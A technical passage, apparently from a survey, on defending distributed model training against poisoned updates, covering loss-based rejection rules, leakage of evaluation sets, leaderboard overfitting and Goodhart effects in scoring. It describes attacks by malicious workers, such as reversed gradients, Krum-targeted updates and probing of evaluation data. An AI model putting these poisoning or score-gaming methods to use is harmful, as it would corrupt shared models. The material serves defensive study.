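*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* tested loss-based rejection against more capable attackers, who designed their submissions to push the shared model as far as possible in the wrong direction, given the coordinator's rule for combining them.

Unlike Zeno, the defence scores each worker by comparing the validation losses of two models, one that combines all submissions and one that leaves out that worker's. The coordinator assumes that at most $c$ workers are malicious and removes the $c$ submissions whose inclusion raises the loss most. It then applies Krum, the trimmed mean or the median to the rest.

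The experiments trained a simple classifier for handwritten digits with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, and used 100 validation images. The table gives the share of test images that the final model misclassified.

| Combining rule | Attack designed for | No attack, no rejection | Attack, no rejection | Attack, loss-based rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 12% |
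| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| Median | Krum | 13% | 17% | 20% |

Rejection completely undid the attack designed for the trimmed mean. It helped little against the attack on Krum and made matters worse with the other two rules. The paper attributes the worse results to the defence sometimes removing honest submissions. The defence always removes 20 submissions, so it removes an honest one for every malicious one it misses.

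The failure with Krum probably comes from testing each worker by leaving it out. Krum chooses a single submission. If several malicious workers send nearly the same model, removing one lets Krum choose another, so the loss hardly changes and each of them appears harmless. Zeno avoids this problem by applying each update separately.

The loss was also a better measure than the error rate. Under the attack on the trimmed mean, removing the submissions that most increased the number of validation errors left the model with an error of 21%, while removing those that most increased the loss left it with 12%. With only 100 images, the error rate moves in steps of one percentage point, so it can't register small changes in the model that the loss can.

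These attackers designed their submissions to defeat Krum or the trimmed mean, not the loss test. The good results in the table may therefore overstate how well the test would do against an attacker who knew about it.

### A threshold for every arrival

A ranking needs a batch of updates to compare. In asynchronous training there is no batch, and one attacker may send many updates in a row under different names. A ranking also accepts $m - b$ updates in every round, even if all of them would raise the loss. Zeno++ has a fixed standard instead. It accepts an update $u$, already scaled to the length of the evaluation gradient $v$, if

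$$\gamma\langle v,u\rangle - \rho\|u\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ lets in updates that appear slightly harmful, since an honest update may look that way by chance. Because the two vectors have the same length, the test is really about the angle $\varphi$ between them:

$$\cos\varphi \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}.$$

With the settings Xie and colleagues used in their experiments, the right-hand side is $0.02 - 0.1/\|v\|^2$. If $v$ has length 1, an update passes when its cosine with $v$ is at least −0.08, an angle of up to about 95 degrees. As training approaches a minimum and $v$ becomes shorter, the test becomes more lenient. Below a length of about 0.31, every update passes, including one that points in exactly the wrong direction, though scaling still limits what such an update can do in one step.

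The convergence theorem for Zeno++ accounts for the quality of the evaluation data by including $V_3$, the average squared distance between the evaluation gradient and the true gradient, in its error term. Xie and colleagues state that this error disappears if the learning rate shrinks as training gets longer, but the theorem's conditions don't allow it to disappear. The theorem requires a penalty $\rho$ of at least $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times a constant, while an update can pass only if $\rho$ is at most $\gamma$ times another constant, so no update passes when $\gamma$ is small enough. Making the first constant shrink along with $\sqrt{\gamma}$ lets updates pass again, but then the error term stops shrinking. The error from the evaluation data therefore remains, which is consistent with Zhao and Wan's use of $V_3$ to derive their estimate of Zeno++'s error.

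In the experiments, 4 or 8 of 10 workers sent their gradients reversed and multiplied by ten. Zeno++ learned more slowly with 8 attackers but still made progress, while unprotected training failed. Kardam, an earlier filter for asynchronous training, was so strict that it rejected nearly 99% of the honest gradients along with every malicious one, and the resulting model was worse than one trained on the coordinator's validation data alone. A defence's detection rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. Kardam's guarantee also assumes a limit on how many updates attackers can send in a row, which these tests exceeded.

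### Weights instead of a cut

A coordinator can also weight updates instead of sorting them sharply into good and bad. FLTrust bases the weights on angles, while BANT bases them on the measured fall in loss. BANT sets negative scores to zero, then divides each remaining score by their sum to get each worker's share. It then averages this share with the worker's previous weight to get the new weight, counting the two equally in the experiments.

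Suppose three workers with equal previous weights of 1/3 score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5. Their shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and their new weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The carried-over part of each weight protects an honest worker from one unlucky round, but it would protect the third worker too. BANT therefore leaves out any update whose current score isn't positive, whatever the worker's weight. If no update has a positive score, the model doesn't change.

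Neither method needs an estimate of how many workers are faulty. Molodtsov and colleagues prove that BANT converges with a single honest worker, up to errors that come from differences between the workers' data and from the limited size of the evaluation set. The guaranteed speed depends on how many workers are honest. With one honest worker in ten and equal mixing, the main term of the bound is 20 times what it would be if all ten were honest and no old weight carried over. The proof also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

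Molodtsov and colleagues compared BANT with Zeno on CIFAR-10, using ten workers and 500 evaluation images. BANT reached between 72% and 86% accuracy under seven attacks, while Zeno stayed at or near the 10% expected from guessing in five of them. But they had set Zeno to discard three updates when between four and seven workers were malicious, which violates the condition $b \ge q$ in every test. The comparison therefore shows mainly that Zeno fails when the coordinator underestimates the number of attackers.

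A second experiment is more informative because it includes other values of $b$. Five hospitals trained a model to recognise atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and the coordinator tested updates on 100 recordings from a public collection. The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed cases and false alarms.

| Attack | Malicious hospitals | Zeno, $b=2$ | Zeno, $b=3$ | BANT |
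|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Wrong labels | 3 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Random vectors | 3 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Reversed honest average at half length | 4 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Small shifts within the honest spread | 2 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

With $b = 3$, Zeno came close to BANT and beat it in one case. BANT's main advantage is that it doesn't require choosing $b$. With $b = 4$, Zeno scored between 0.62 and 0.72, so discarding too many updates lowers quality somewhat but is far less harmful than discarding too few.

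In the attack with four malicious hospitals, each sends −0.5 times the honest update. With $b = 2$, the coordinator averages one honest update and two malicious ones, which cancel it. With $b = 3$, only one malicious update remains, and a quarter of the honest step survives. The theorem's condition isn't met in either case, but the attack is mild enough for the model to learn with $b = 3$.

The last row is harder to explain, because Zeno failed even though only two hospitals were malicious and $b = 2$ met the condition. Each hospital's data differed from the others' and from the public recordings, so the scores may not have ranked the updates correctly. Discarding a third update may have compensated for any ranking errors.

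AutoBANT, from the same paper as BANT, searches for the weights with which the combined update lowers the evaluation loss most. Its guarantee covers non-convex losses, and testing the combined update removes the mismatch between scoring updates singly and applying them together. However, it fits the weights closely to the evaluation data. With 100 evaluation images it failed to converge, while BANT remained stable. Under one attack, extending the search from 60 to 75 steps reduced the final accuracy from 83% to 72%, which Molodtsov and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a single worker. The counterexample to Zeno's theorem also arises because the coordinator uses a small sample both to choose the update and to judge the result.

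### Ratings built over many rounds

The rules so far require the coordinator to score every update before it decides. Gauntlet uses far fewer scores. In each round of the run described by Lidin and colleagues, the coordinator picked five workers at random, scored their updates and ranked them. It treated the ranking as the result of a match and passed it to OpenSkill, a rating system like those online games use to estimate players' skill from their finishing order. OpenSkill can compare two workers who have never appeared in the same match from their results against common opponents.

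The coordinator multiplies a worker's rating by a factor that reflects whether the worker seems to have trained on its assigned data. It then averages the updates of only the top $G = 15$ workers, with equal weight.

Ranking can handle scores that jump from round to round, and it prevents one lucky score from dominating a worker's record, but it ignores how much damage an update does. If three updates score 0.012, 0.010 and −3, the worker that scored −3 has lost one match, just as it would have with a score of 0.009. Zeno++ would treat those two scores very differently.

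The ratings also react slowly. With 60 workers, the coordinator would score each one once in 12 rounds on average, and each would have about an 18% chance of going 20 rounds without being scored. A worker could earn a place in the top 15 with good updates and then send harmful ones for some time. Gauntlet checks the top workers more often for missed deadlines, malformed files and outdated copies of the model, and lowers their standing when they fail. But these checks don't measure whether an update is useful.

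Zeno's ranking argument doesn't apply to this rule, because a high rating is based on a worker's past updates, not the one it has just sent. Lidin and colleagues support Gauntlet with simulations and a live run instead of a convergence proof. They acknowledge that a single harmful update can enter the average before the sender's rating falls, such as a vector long enough to disrupt the whole average. Scaling every update to the same length reduces that risk.

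## Keeping the evaluation data unpredictable, and overfitting to it when it is reused

Every acceptance rule depends on a loss that the coordinator measures on a limited number of examples. A worker that knows which examples these are can fit its update to them instead of improving the model in general. The coordinator can prevent this by keeping the examples secret or by choosing them too late for anyone to prepare for them. Even then, if it picks the best of many noisy scores, it can overestimate how good the chosen update is.

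### Where the examples come from

One option is for the coordinator to collect a private set of examples once and use it in every round. FLTrust does this with about a hundred trusted examples, and the analysis of BANT also uses a fixed private set. The set has to stay secret for the whole run.

Zeno instead draws a fresh, independent sample each round, after the updates have arrived. Xie and colleagues assume that faulty workers may know the distribution the examples come from, but not which examples the coordinator will draw.

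Gauntlet takes random slices of a public training corpus. The 1.2-billion-parameter run that Lidin and colleagues describe used FineWebEdu, a public collection of web text. For the Covenant run, they took most of the text from DCLM, another public collection, and hosted it in pieces for workers to download.

Workers can read all of this text in advance, but Gauntlet requires only that nobody knows which slice comes next. The best way to prepare for an unknown slice is to lower the loss on the whole corpus, which is the purpose of the run. The main phase of the Covenant run used about 1.09 trillion tokens, and a worker at the basic settings trained on 11.8 million per round, so a randomly chosen passage had about a 1 in 92,000 chance of being one the worker had just trained on.

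### If workers can guess the draw

Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and the curvature is 1 in every direction. The gradient on the evaluation sample is the true gradient plus sampling noise that is perpendicular to it and has squared length 4. With a test step of 0.1, a worker that sends the exact true gradient scores 0.095 on average. A worker that knows the sample can send the sample's own gradient and score 0.475, five times as much, although its update would lower the true loss by only 0.075, compared with 0.095 for the true gradient.

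Scaling every update to length 1 doesn't solve the problem. The worker that knows the sample then scores 0.219, still more than twice the exact gradient's score, while its true progress falls to 0.040. If all workers fit their updates to the same sample, they share the same noise, so averaging the updates no longer removes it.

Partial knowledge of the sample helps the worker much less. If the worker knows only that the sample is one of $K$ equally likely candidates, it can send the average of their gradients. Without scaling, its expected score is then $0.095(1 + 4/K)$. This is 40% more than the exact gradient would score if there are ten candidates, and 4% more if there are a hundred.

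How the coordinator makes its random choice therefore matters, but Lidin and colleagues don't explain it. In the pseudocode for Gauntlet, the function that draws the random data takes only the worker's identity and the round number as inputs. If the live system also had no hidden source of randomness, workers could have predicted which data they would be tested on. Gauntlet already ignores updates that arrive outside a short submission window, so the coordinator could draw the sample after the window closes.

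A coordinator that wants to prove it didn't pick test data that suited it can tie the choice to a public event. Botcoin's *Evaluation*, an undated documentation page from a crypto project that scores changes to a document-search system, describes one way to do this. The coordinator records when a submission arrives, then waits for a later block of a public blockchain. The block's hash is a number nobody can know before the block exists. The coordinator combines it with a secret and a fingerprint of the submission, and uses the result to select the test data. The page gives no evidence of how well this design withstands attack.

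### Luck inflates the best score

Late sampling stops workers from fitting their updates to the sample, but luck can still mislead the coordinator. Suppose 20 workers send different updates, none of which changes the true loss, so their scores are noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is normal and independent, the best of the 20 scores is $1.87\sigma$ on average.

If the gain varies by 0.05 from example to example and the sample has 400 examples, $\sigma$ is 0.0025. The best of the worthless updates then appears to lower the loss by 0.0047, so an honest update with a true gain of 0.001 would usually rank below it. The coordinator has used the same noisy numbers to choose the winner and to judge it, so this can happen even when no one cheats. The attackers in the counterexample to Zeno's theorem produce this effect on purpose.

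Scoring the winning update again on a second, independent sample removes the bias. Each first score is $d_i + e_i$, where $d_i$ is the true gain and $e_i$ is the noise. The update $j$ with the highest score won partly because $e_j$ was large, so $e_j$ averages $1.87\sigma$ in the example rather than zero. On the second sample, the same update scores $d_j + e'_j$. The new noise $e'_j$ did not affect the choice, so it averages zero whichever update won, and the second score is an unbiased estimate of $d_j$.

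The second sample also prevents most false acceptances. If the coordinator accepts an update when its score is more than two standard errors above zero, at least one of the 20 worthless updates passes in 37% of rounds. If the winner must pass again on a new sample, one gets through in fewer than 1% of rounds. Retesting only the winner takes little extra computation, because scoring 20 workers' updates on $n$ examples takes $21n$ forward passes and the second test adds $2n$. A coordinator that averages several updates can test the average the same way.

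The coordinator must not keep reusing the second sample. If the winner fails and the coordinator tries runners-up until one passes, it is selecting on noise again. Botcoin also uses two samples, one as a first test and the other to make it less likely that an update passes by luck.

### How a fixed set leaks through its scores

Workers can also learn about a fixed private set from the scores they receive, even if they never see any of its examples. The theory of this leak comes mostly from machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows how well these match hidden labels.

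Reusing evaluation data does little damage if participants can't react to scores. If they choose $k$ submissions in advance, and the loss on each of $n$ examples lies between 0 and 1, the probability that any measured loss differs from its true loss by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples, all the measured losses are within 0.037 of the true losses with at least 95% probability.

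The guarantee no longer holds once a submission can depend on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with submissions of random yes-or-no guesses. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but by chance about half of them score slightly higher on the hidden set, averaging 50.6% if the set has 4,000 examples. A majority vote among these higher-scoring submissions combines their chance agreements with the hidden labels. With 1,000 initial submissions, a normal approximation puts the vote's score at about 61%, although its accuracy on new examples is still 50%. That gap of about 11 points is three times the limit on the error for submissions chosen in advance.

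With $k$ scores computed on $n$ examples, the error from this attack grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, while for submissions chosen in advance it grows only like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. To keep the attack's error constant while giving out a thousand times as many scores, the coordinator needs a thousand times as many examples. Blum and Hardt ran the attack against the scoring method used by Kaggle, a large competition platform. They used 4,000 labels to compute the leaderboard score and 8,000 others to check it. The attack strongly inflated the leaderboard score, but performance on the other labels stayed at chance.

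Workers could learn about a coordinator's fixed evaluation set in much the same way. A loss score is roughly the test step times the dot product of the update and the evaluation gradient, so every exact score reveals the size of that gradient in the update's direction. The gradient changes with the shared model, but it still reflects the peculiarities of the same examples.

Hiding the scores isn't enough if workers can infer them from payments or from which updates enter the model. The coordinator in Gauntlet posts normalised scores on a public blockchain because they determine the rewards. This does little harm as long as the coordinator draws a new slice each time from a huge corpus, because knowing how an update scored on an old slice doesn't help much with the next. If it draws from a pool of a few hundred examples, the same examples recur, and workers can learn almost as much about the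 pool from the scores as they could about a fixed set.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when a submission clearly beats the participant's previous best. The coordinator chooses a step size $\eta$ and starts with a published loss of infinity. For each submission, the Ladder works as follows:

1. Measure the submission's loss on the private set.
2. If this loss is lower than the published loss by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish the result.
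3. Otherwise, publish the old value again.

The table follows five submissions with $\eta = 0.01$.

| Submission | Measured loss | Must be below | Published loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | any value | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.496 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.487 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.492 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.478 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The participant can't tell from the published loss whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or far worse. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the published loss can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, so the participant learns little about the evaluation set, no matter how many submissions it makes.

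The theorem makes this precise. If $R_t$ is the published loss after $t$ submissions and $L_t$ is the lowest true loss among them, then

$$\Pr\{|L_t - R_t| > \varepsilon + \eta\} \le \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

If the coordinator wants a total error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula with $\eta = 0.035$ requires about 43,000 examples for 1,000 submissions and 68,000 for a million. The number of examples needed therefore grows slowly with the number of submissions, but quickly with the accuracy required. With the best choice of $\eta$, the error shrinks like $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many examples. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, a rate at which halving the error would take four times as many.

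Under the attack with random guesses, the Ladder's error stayed within the range that luck would produce in the best of $k$ random submissions. Blum and Hardt ran this experiment with a version that sets the step automatically, from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. The theorem doesn't cover this version, and they call its significance test mainly heuristic. On 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, so honest participants lost little.

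The basic Ladder tracks each participant separately, which assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that with $M$ accounts, about $M/\varepsilon^3$ examples are enough to keep the error within $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. By this guarantee, if an operator doubles its accounts, the coordinator needs twice as many examples. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious version with one Ladder per leaderboard position, which doesn't depend on who owns an account. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a vulnerability that makes the Ladder overfit severely when the sample is small.

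In a training run, the Ladder is better suited to checking whether the shared model has improved than to paying individual workers. The step of 0.035 calculated above is 35 times the 0.001 gain an honest update might achieve, so most useful updates wouldn't change the published value. The theorem also requires losses between 0 and 1, but a language model's loss has no upper limit, so the coordinator would have to cap and rescale it.

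### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses the private set to check results that participants have obtained on data they can see. A query is any function that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a model classifies it correctly. The coordinator sets a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. It then proceeds like this:

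1. Add random noise to $T$.
2. For each query, calculate its average on the visible data and on the private set, and compare the gap between them with the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the average on the visible data.
4. If the gap is larger, return the average on the private set plus noise, reduce $B$ by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when $B$ reaches zero.

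The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked. Its scale is $2\sigma$ for the threshold, $4\sigma$ for the comparison and $\sigma$ for the returned average.

With a threshold of 0.04 and no noise, a participant whose model is 52% accurate on the visible data and 51% on the private set receives 52%. It already knew that figure, so it learns only that the two accuracies roughly agree. If the model is 63% accurate on the visible data and 50% on the private set, the participant receives 50% and the budget falls by one.

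Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, all answers to $m$ queries are within $\tau$ of the truth until participants have overfitted $B$ times. The number of private examples this requires is of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left(B, \sqrt{B}\right),$$

apart from a further logarithmic factor next to $\sqrt{B}$. The number of queries can thus grow exponentially with the size of the set, as long as few of them overfit. The constants are very large, however. For 1,000 queries, ten of which may overfit, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem's explicit conditions call for about 17 million examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't intended for direct use.

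One experiment used 10,000 visible and 10,000 private examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier from a vote of 500 of them. Its measured accuracy on the private set was over 63%.

The large false result comes from adding up many tiny correlations. Among attributes that pass the test by luck, the correlation on the private set averages about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. The sum of 500 such attributes leans towards the correct label by $500 \times 0.015 \approx 7.6$, against a random spread of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$. This lean of about a third of a standard deviation makes the sum correct for 63% of the private examples.

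When the same analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04, the overfitting disappeared. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

An attacker can use up Thresholdout's budget by deliberately submitting results that fit only the visible data. With $B = 10$, ten such queries shut the check down for everyone. Giving each participant a separate budget would help only if an operator couldn't register as many participants as it liked.

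### Evidence that ordinary reuse does little damage

The worst cases in the theory seem to be rare when people compete normally. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during a competition, and a private part, which determines the winners at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) used this division to study 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their scores would have dropped on the private part.

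Kaggle competitors mostly did not overfit to the public test data, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Any overfitting among top submissions was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps between public and private scores. One of these had split its data non-randomly, and the others had very small test sets, or many recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Their most sensitive statistical test found more large gaps than chance would explain, especially among the best submissions, so they don't rule out mild overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

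*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports model accuracy on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. Each additional percentage point on the old test went with 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If researchers had mainly been overfitting to the old tests, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

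Blum and Hardt offer a partial explanation. Someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder algorithm, so little information about the test set leaks.

Kaggle picks winners by their scores on the private part of the test data, so a participant gains little by overfitting to the public part. But a coordinator that pays workers for their scores on a reused set rewards overfitting directly. Workers can also send updates just to probe the set, which few people honestly trying to build a better model would do. Kaggle limits how often participants can submit, but a limit per account does little when a worker can open more accounts for free.

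An error that hardly matters on Kaggle could make the ranking of updates wrong. A bias of one percentage point rarely changes which of two finished models scores higher if they differ by five points. But if honest workers' updates differ in loss by only a thousandth, even a very small bias can change who gets paid.

Small private sets need particular caution. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites ARC Prize, which runs an AI reasoning competition. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Some loss-based defences also used around 100 evaluation examples, and a long training run with many workers could quickly reach 10,000 scores.

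### What the defences cost

Drawing new evaluation data each round gives the strongest protection, but the coordinator needs plenty of data, which is easy to get for web text but hard to get for medical recordings. New samples also make scores from different rounds difficult to compare, since one sample may be easier to improve on than another. Gauntlet avoids this problem because its rankings don't compare scores across rounds.

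Coarser scores reveal less about the held-out data, but ordinary rounding gives little protection. Blum and Hardt's attack still works in theory when each score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 for 4,000 examples, and Kaggle rounded scores much more finely, to 0.00001. Even yes-or-no answers leak some information. Dwork and colleagues propose a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which returns only whether a result fails a check. For 10,000 examples, 1,000 queries and a tolerance of 0.05, their guarantee allows only three failures. Coarse scores also make payment less fair, because two workers can receive the same score for different amounts of progress.

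Delaying scores reduces the number of times workers can react. Blum and Hardt describe an earlier algorithm whose error grows like $\sqrt{r\log k/n}$, where $r$ is the number of rounds of adaptation. If the coordinator reports 10,000 scores in ten batches, $r$ is at most 10. But honest workers then wait longer to learn that their software is faulty. The delay also hides nothing if the coordinator immediately publishes which updates it accepted.

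Added noise hides small differences from both attackers and honest workers. The coordinator also has to prevent repeated queries, since a worker that gets 100 independently noisy scores for the same update can average them and remove nine tenths of the noise. Returning the same noisy score whenever an identical update is submitted prevents this, but a worker can still submit slightly different updates and average their scores.

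Rotation means using a private set for a limited time and then replacing it. If the coordinator divides 100,000 examples into ten sets, each score uses 10,000 examples, and its standard error is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with all 100,000. The coordinator can also reserve a group of examples that never influences scores or payments, as Kaggle does until the end of a competition. If the shared model keeps improving on the sets in use but not on the reserved examples, workers have probably been fitting the evaluation data. To keep this check reliable, the coordinator has to use the reserved examples rarely and keep the results private.

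## Updates that raise the score without improving the final model

Fresh evaluation data stop a worker from fitting its update to particular examples, but the coordinator still measures only how much one update lowers the average loss in one round. The run is meant to produce a good final model, and a worker that wants to be paid has no reason to care whether its update helps with that as long as it scores well.

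The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. Selecting for a noisy measure also selects for luck, which is why the best of 20 worthless updates can look useful. Hard optimisation can push a system into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In the "cobra effect", people rewarded for a measure change something that its designer assumed would stay fixed. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

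The damage isn't always serious. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. Scaling updates to a standard length limits the gap in any one round, but small gaps can still add up over thousands of rounds.

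### Better now, worse at the end

Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{200}y^2$, which is steep in $x$ and shallow in $y$. Training starts at $x = 0$ and $y = 10$, where the loss is 0.5. A worker computes the gradient for $y$ exactly, but its gradient for $x$ contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. The worker multiplies its gradient by a step size, and the coordinator applies the result.

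A large step makes more progress on $y$ but also moves $x$ away from its best value. In the first round, a step size of 0.01 has the best expected score, while 0.5 has an expected score of −0.12. The table shows the expected loss over time if the worker keeps to 0.01, or if it uses 0.5 for 800 rounds and then drops to 0.01.

| After round | Step size 0.01 throughout | Step size 0.5, then 0.01 after round 800 |
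|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 800 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.006 |

For the first 40 rounds, the large steps leave the model worse than it was at the start. They still produce a better final model because progress on $y$ takes hundreds of rounds, while the noise in $x$ doesn't accumulate and a short period of small steps at the end removes it. Choosing the best step size again each round hardly helps. The chosen step size never exceeds 0.02, and the loss after 1,000 rounds is still above 0.3.

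Wu, Ren and colleagues analysed the same kind of problem, with 1,000 parameters and 250 training steps, in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). They compared three ways to set the learning rate and the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Choosing both at every step to minimise the next loss gave a final expected loss of 63.86. The best fixed values gave 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 gave 4.25. That schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate.

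The bias arises only when gradients are noisy and curvature differs between directions. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the step-by-step choice matched the optimised schedule. They also proved that, without momentum, the step-by-step choice is optimal when curvature and noise are the same in every direction. Neural network training usually has both noisy gradients and uneven curvature.

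A somewhat longer horizon doesn't solve the problem. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues optimised one learning-rate schedule for the loss after 100 steps and another for the loss after 20,000. At step 20,000, the first schedule's training loss was more than a thousand times the second's, although the gap in classification errors was smaller. A worker in the Covenant run took 30 steps between reports, so a score for one round covers a shorter horizon than the 100 steps used for the first schedule.

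Wu and colleagues studied automatic tuning on small networks, not paid workers, and a worker can't choose the length of its update if the coordinator rescales it. But a worker that trains for many steps before reporting can still lower its learning rate towards the end of the round. This removes noise in the steep directions and improves the score, but it reduces movement in the shallow ones. Testing updates one at a time also overstates the harm from noise. In the example, averaging 15 workers' gradients cuts the noise variance to a fifteenth and raises the best step size for the first round from 0.01 to 0.15. The score therefore favours smaller steps than are best even for the next round.

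A short test step has the opposite effect, rewarding overly long updates unless the coordinator scales them. The noise, the test step and the scaling determine which effect is stronger.

In the Covenant run, the organisers made some of the long-term decisions themselves. Lidin and colleagues held the recommended local learning rate flat for 13,500 steps midway through the run, because participation was lower than planned and the model needed a longer schedule to reach its token target. When the loss began to level off at about step 110,000, they lowered the step size for the averaged update from 1 to 0.65, which helped. If the short-horizon result carries over to large models, a one-round score would have favoured such a cut much earlier. Workers couldn't change the step size for the averaged update, but they ran their own local training.

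A better test would train the copy for some steps with a falling learning rate before measuring its loss. In the 1,000-parameter problem, adding 50 such steps made the measure favour higher learning rates. Running 50 training steps for every update would take far more compute than the forward passes that the loss score needs, so a coordinator could probably run this test only occasionally, on the shared model.

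### Abilities missing from the evaluation data

The score also depends on which text the coordinator tests on. Suppose the coordinator wants a model that is equally good at web text and computer code, and a worker can spend its computing time training on either. Training on web text lowers the loss by 0.010 on web text and 0.002 on code. Training on code lowers it by 0.001 on web text and 0.013 on code. Training on code is better on average, lowering the loss by 0.007 compared with 0.006. But a coordinator that tests only on web text scores training on web text ten times as high as training on code.

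While all workers train on the prescribed corpus, the data mix stays constant, and a fall in web-text loss may be a fair sign of general progress. Once pay depends on that loss, workers have a reason to change the mix, which would make the loss a less reliable sign of progress (a cobra effect). They only need to know what kind of text the coordinator draws, not the specific evaluation examples, so sampling those examples late doesn't help.

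Gauntlet tests updates on its training corpus, so its score departs from the model's purpose mainly where the corpus does. After the Covenant run's main phase on web text, Lidin and colleagues added a short phase on about 14.2 billion tokens: 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 25% ordinary web text. Under a score based on web text, a worker that added its own code or mathematics during the main phase would earn credit only for whatever improved the model's predictions of web text. Gauntlet's check on assigned data doesn't control the mix, because a worker may train on other text too.

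Testing on a blend corrects much of this. In the example above, training on code scores slightly higher under an equal blend. Workers would then move to code until the gains there shrank and web text scored higher again, a correction that doesn't happen when testing only on web text. But the coordinator still has to choose the proportions. If mathematics makes up 13% of the evaluation tokens, an update that improves only mathematics gets 13% of the score it would get for the same improvement on all text, however much the eventual users care about mathematics. Loss on ordinary text is also only indirectly related to many abilities, such as following instructions.

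Separate benchmarks can show that the shared model lags in an ability, but not which workers neglected it. During the 72-billion-parameter run, the organisers compared an early version of the model with K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size, at similar points in training. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* reports that the early version was ahead on two sets of science questions and slightly behind on a test of common-sense sentence completion and a broad test of knowledge. Differences in data or training recipe can produce the same pattern.

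### Updates that help alone but not together

A coordinator that scores updates separately can also misjudge what they are worth in combination. If it applies two updates $u$ and $v$ together with step $\beta$, the expansion used earlier for a single update gives

$$\text{gain}(u+v) \approx \text{gain}(u) + \text{gain}(v) - \beta^2 u^\top H v.$$

The last term corrects for overlap. It reduces the joint gain when both updates move the model in similar directions and the loss curves upward along them. It can also be negative, in which case the joint gain exceeds the sum of the two updates' scores.

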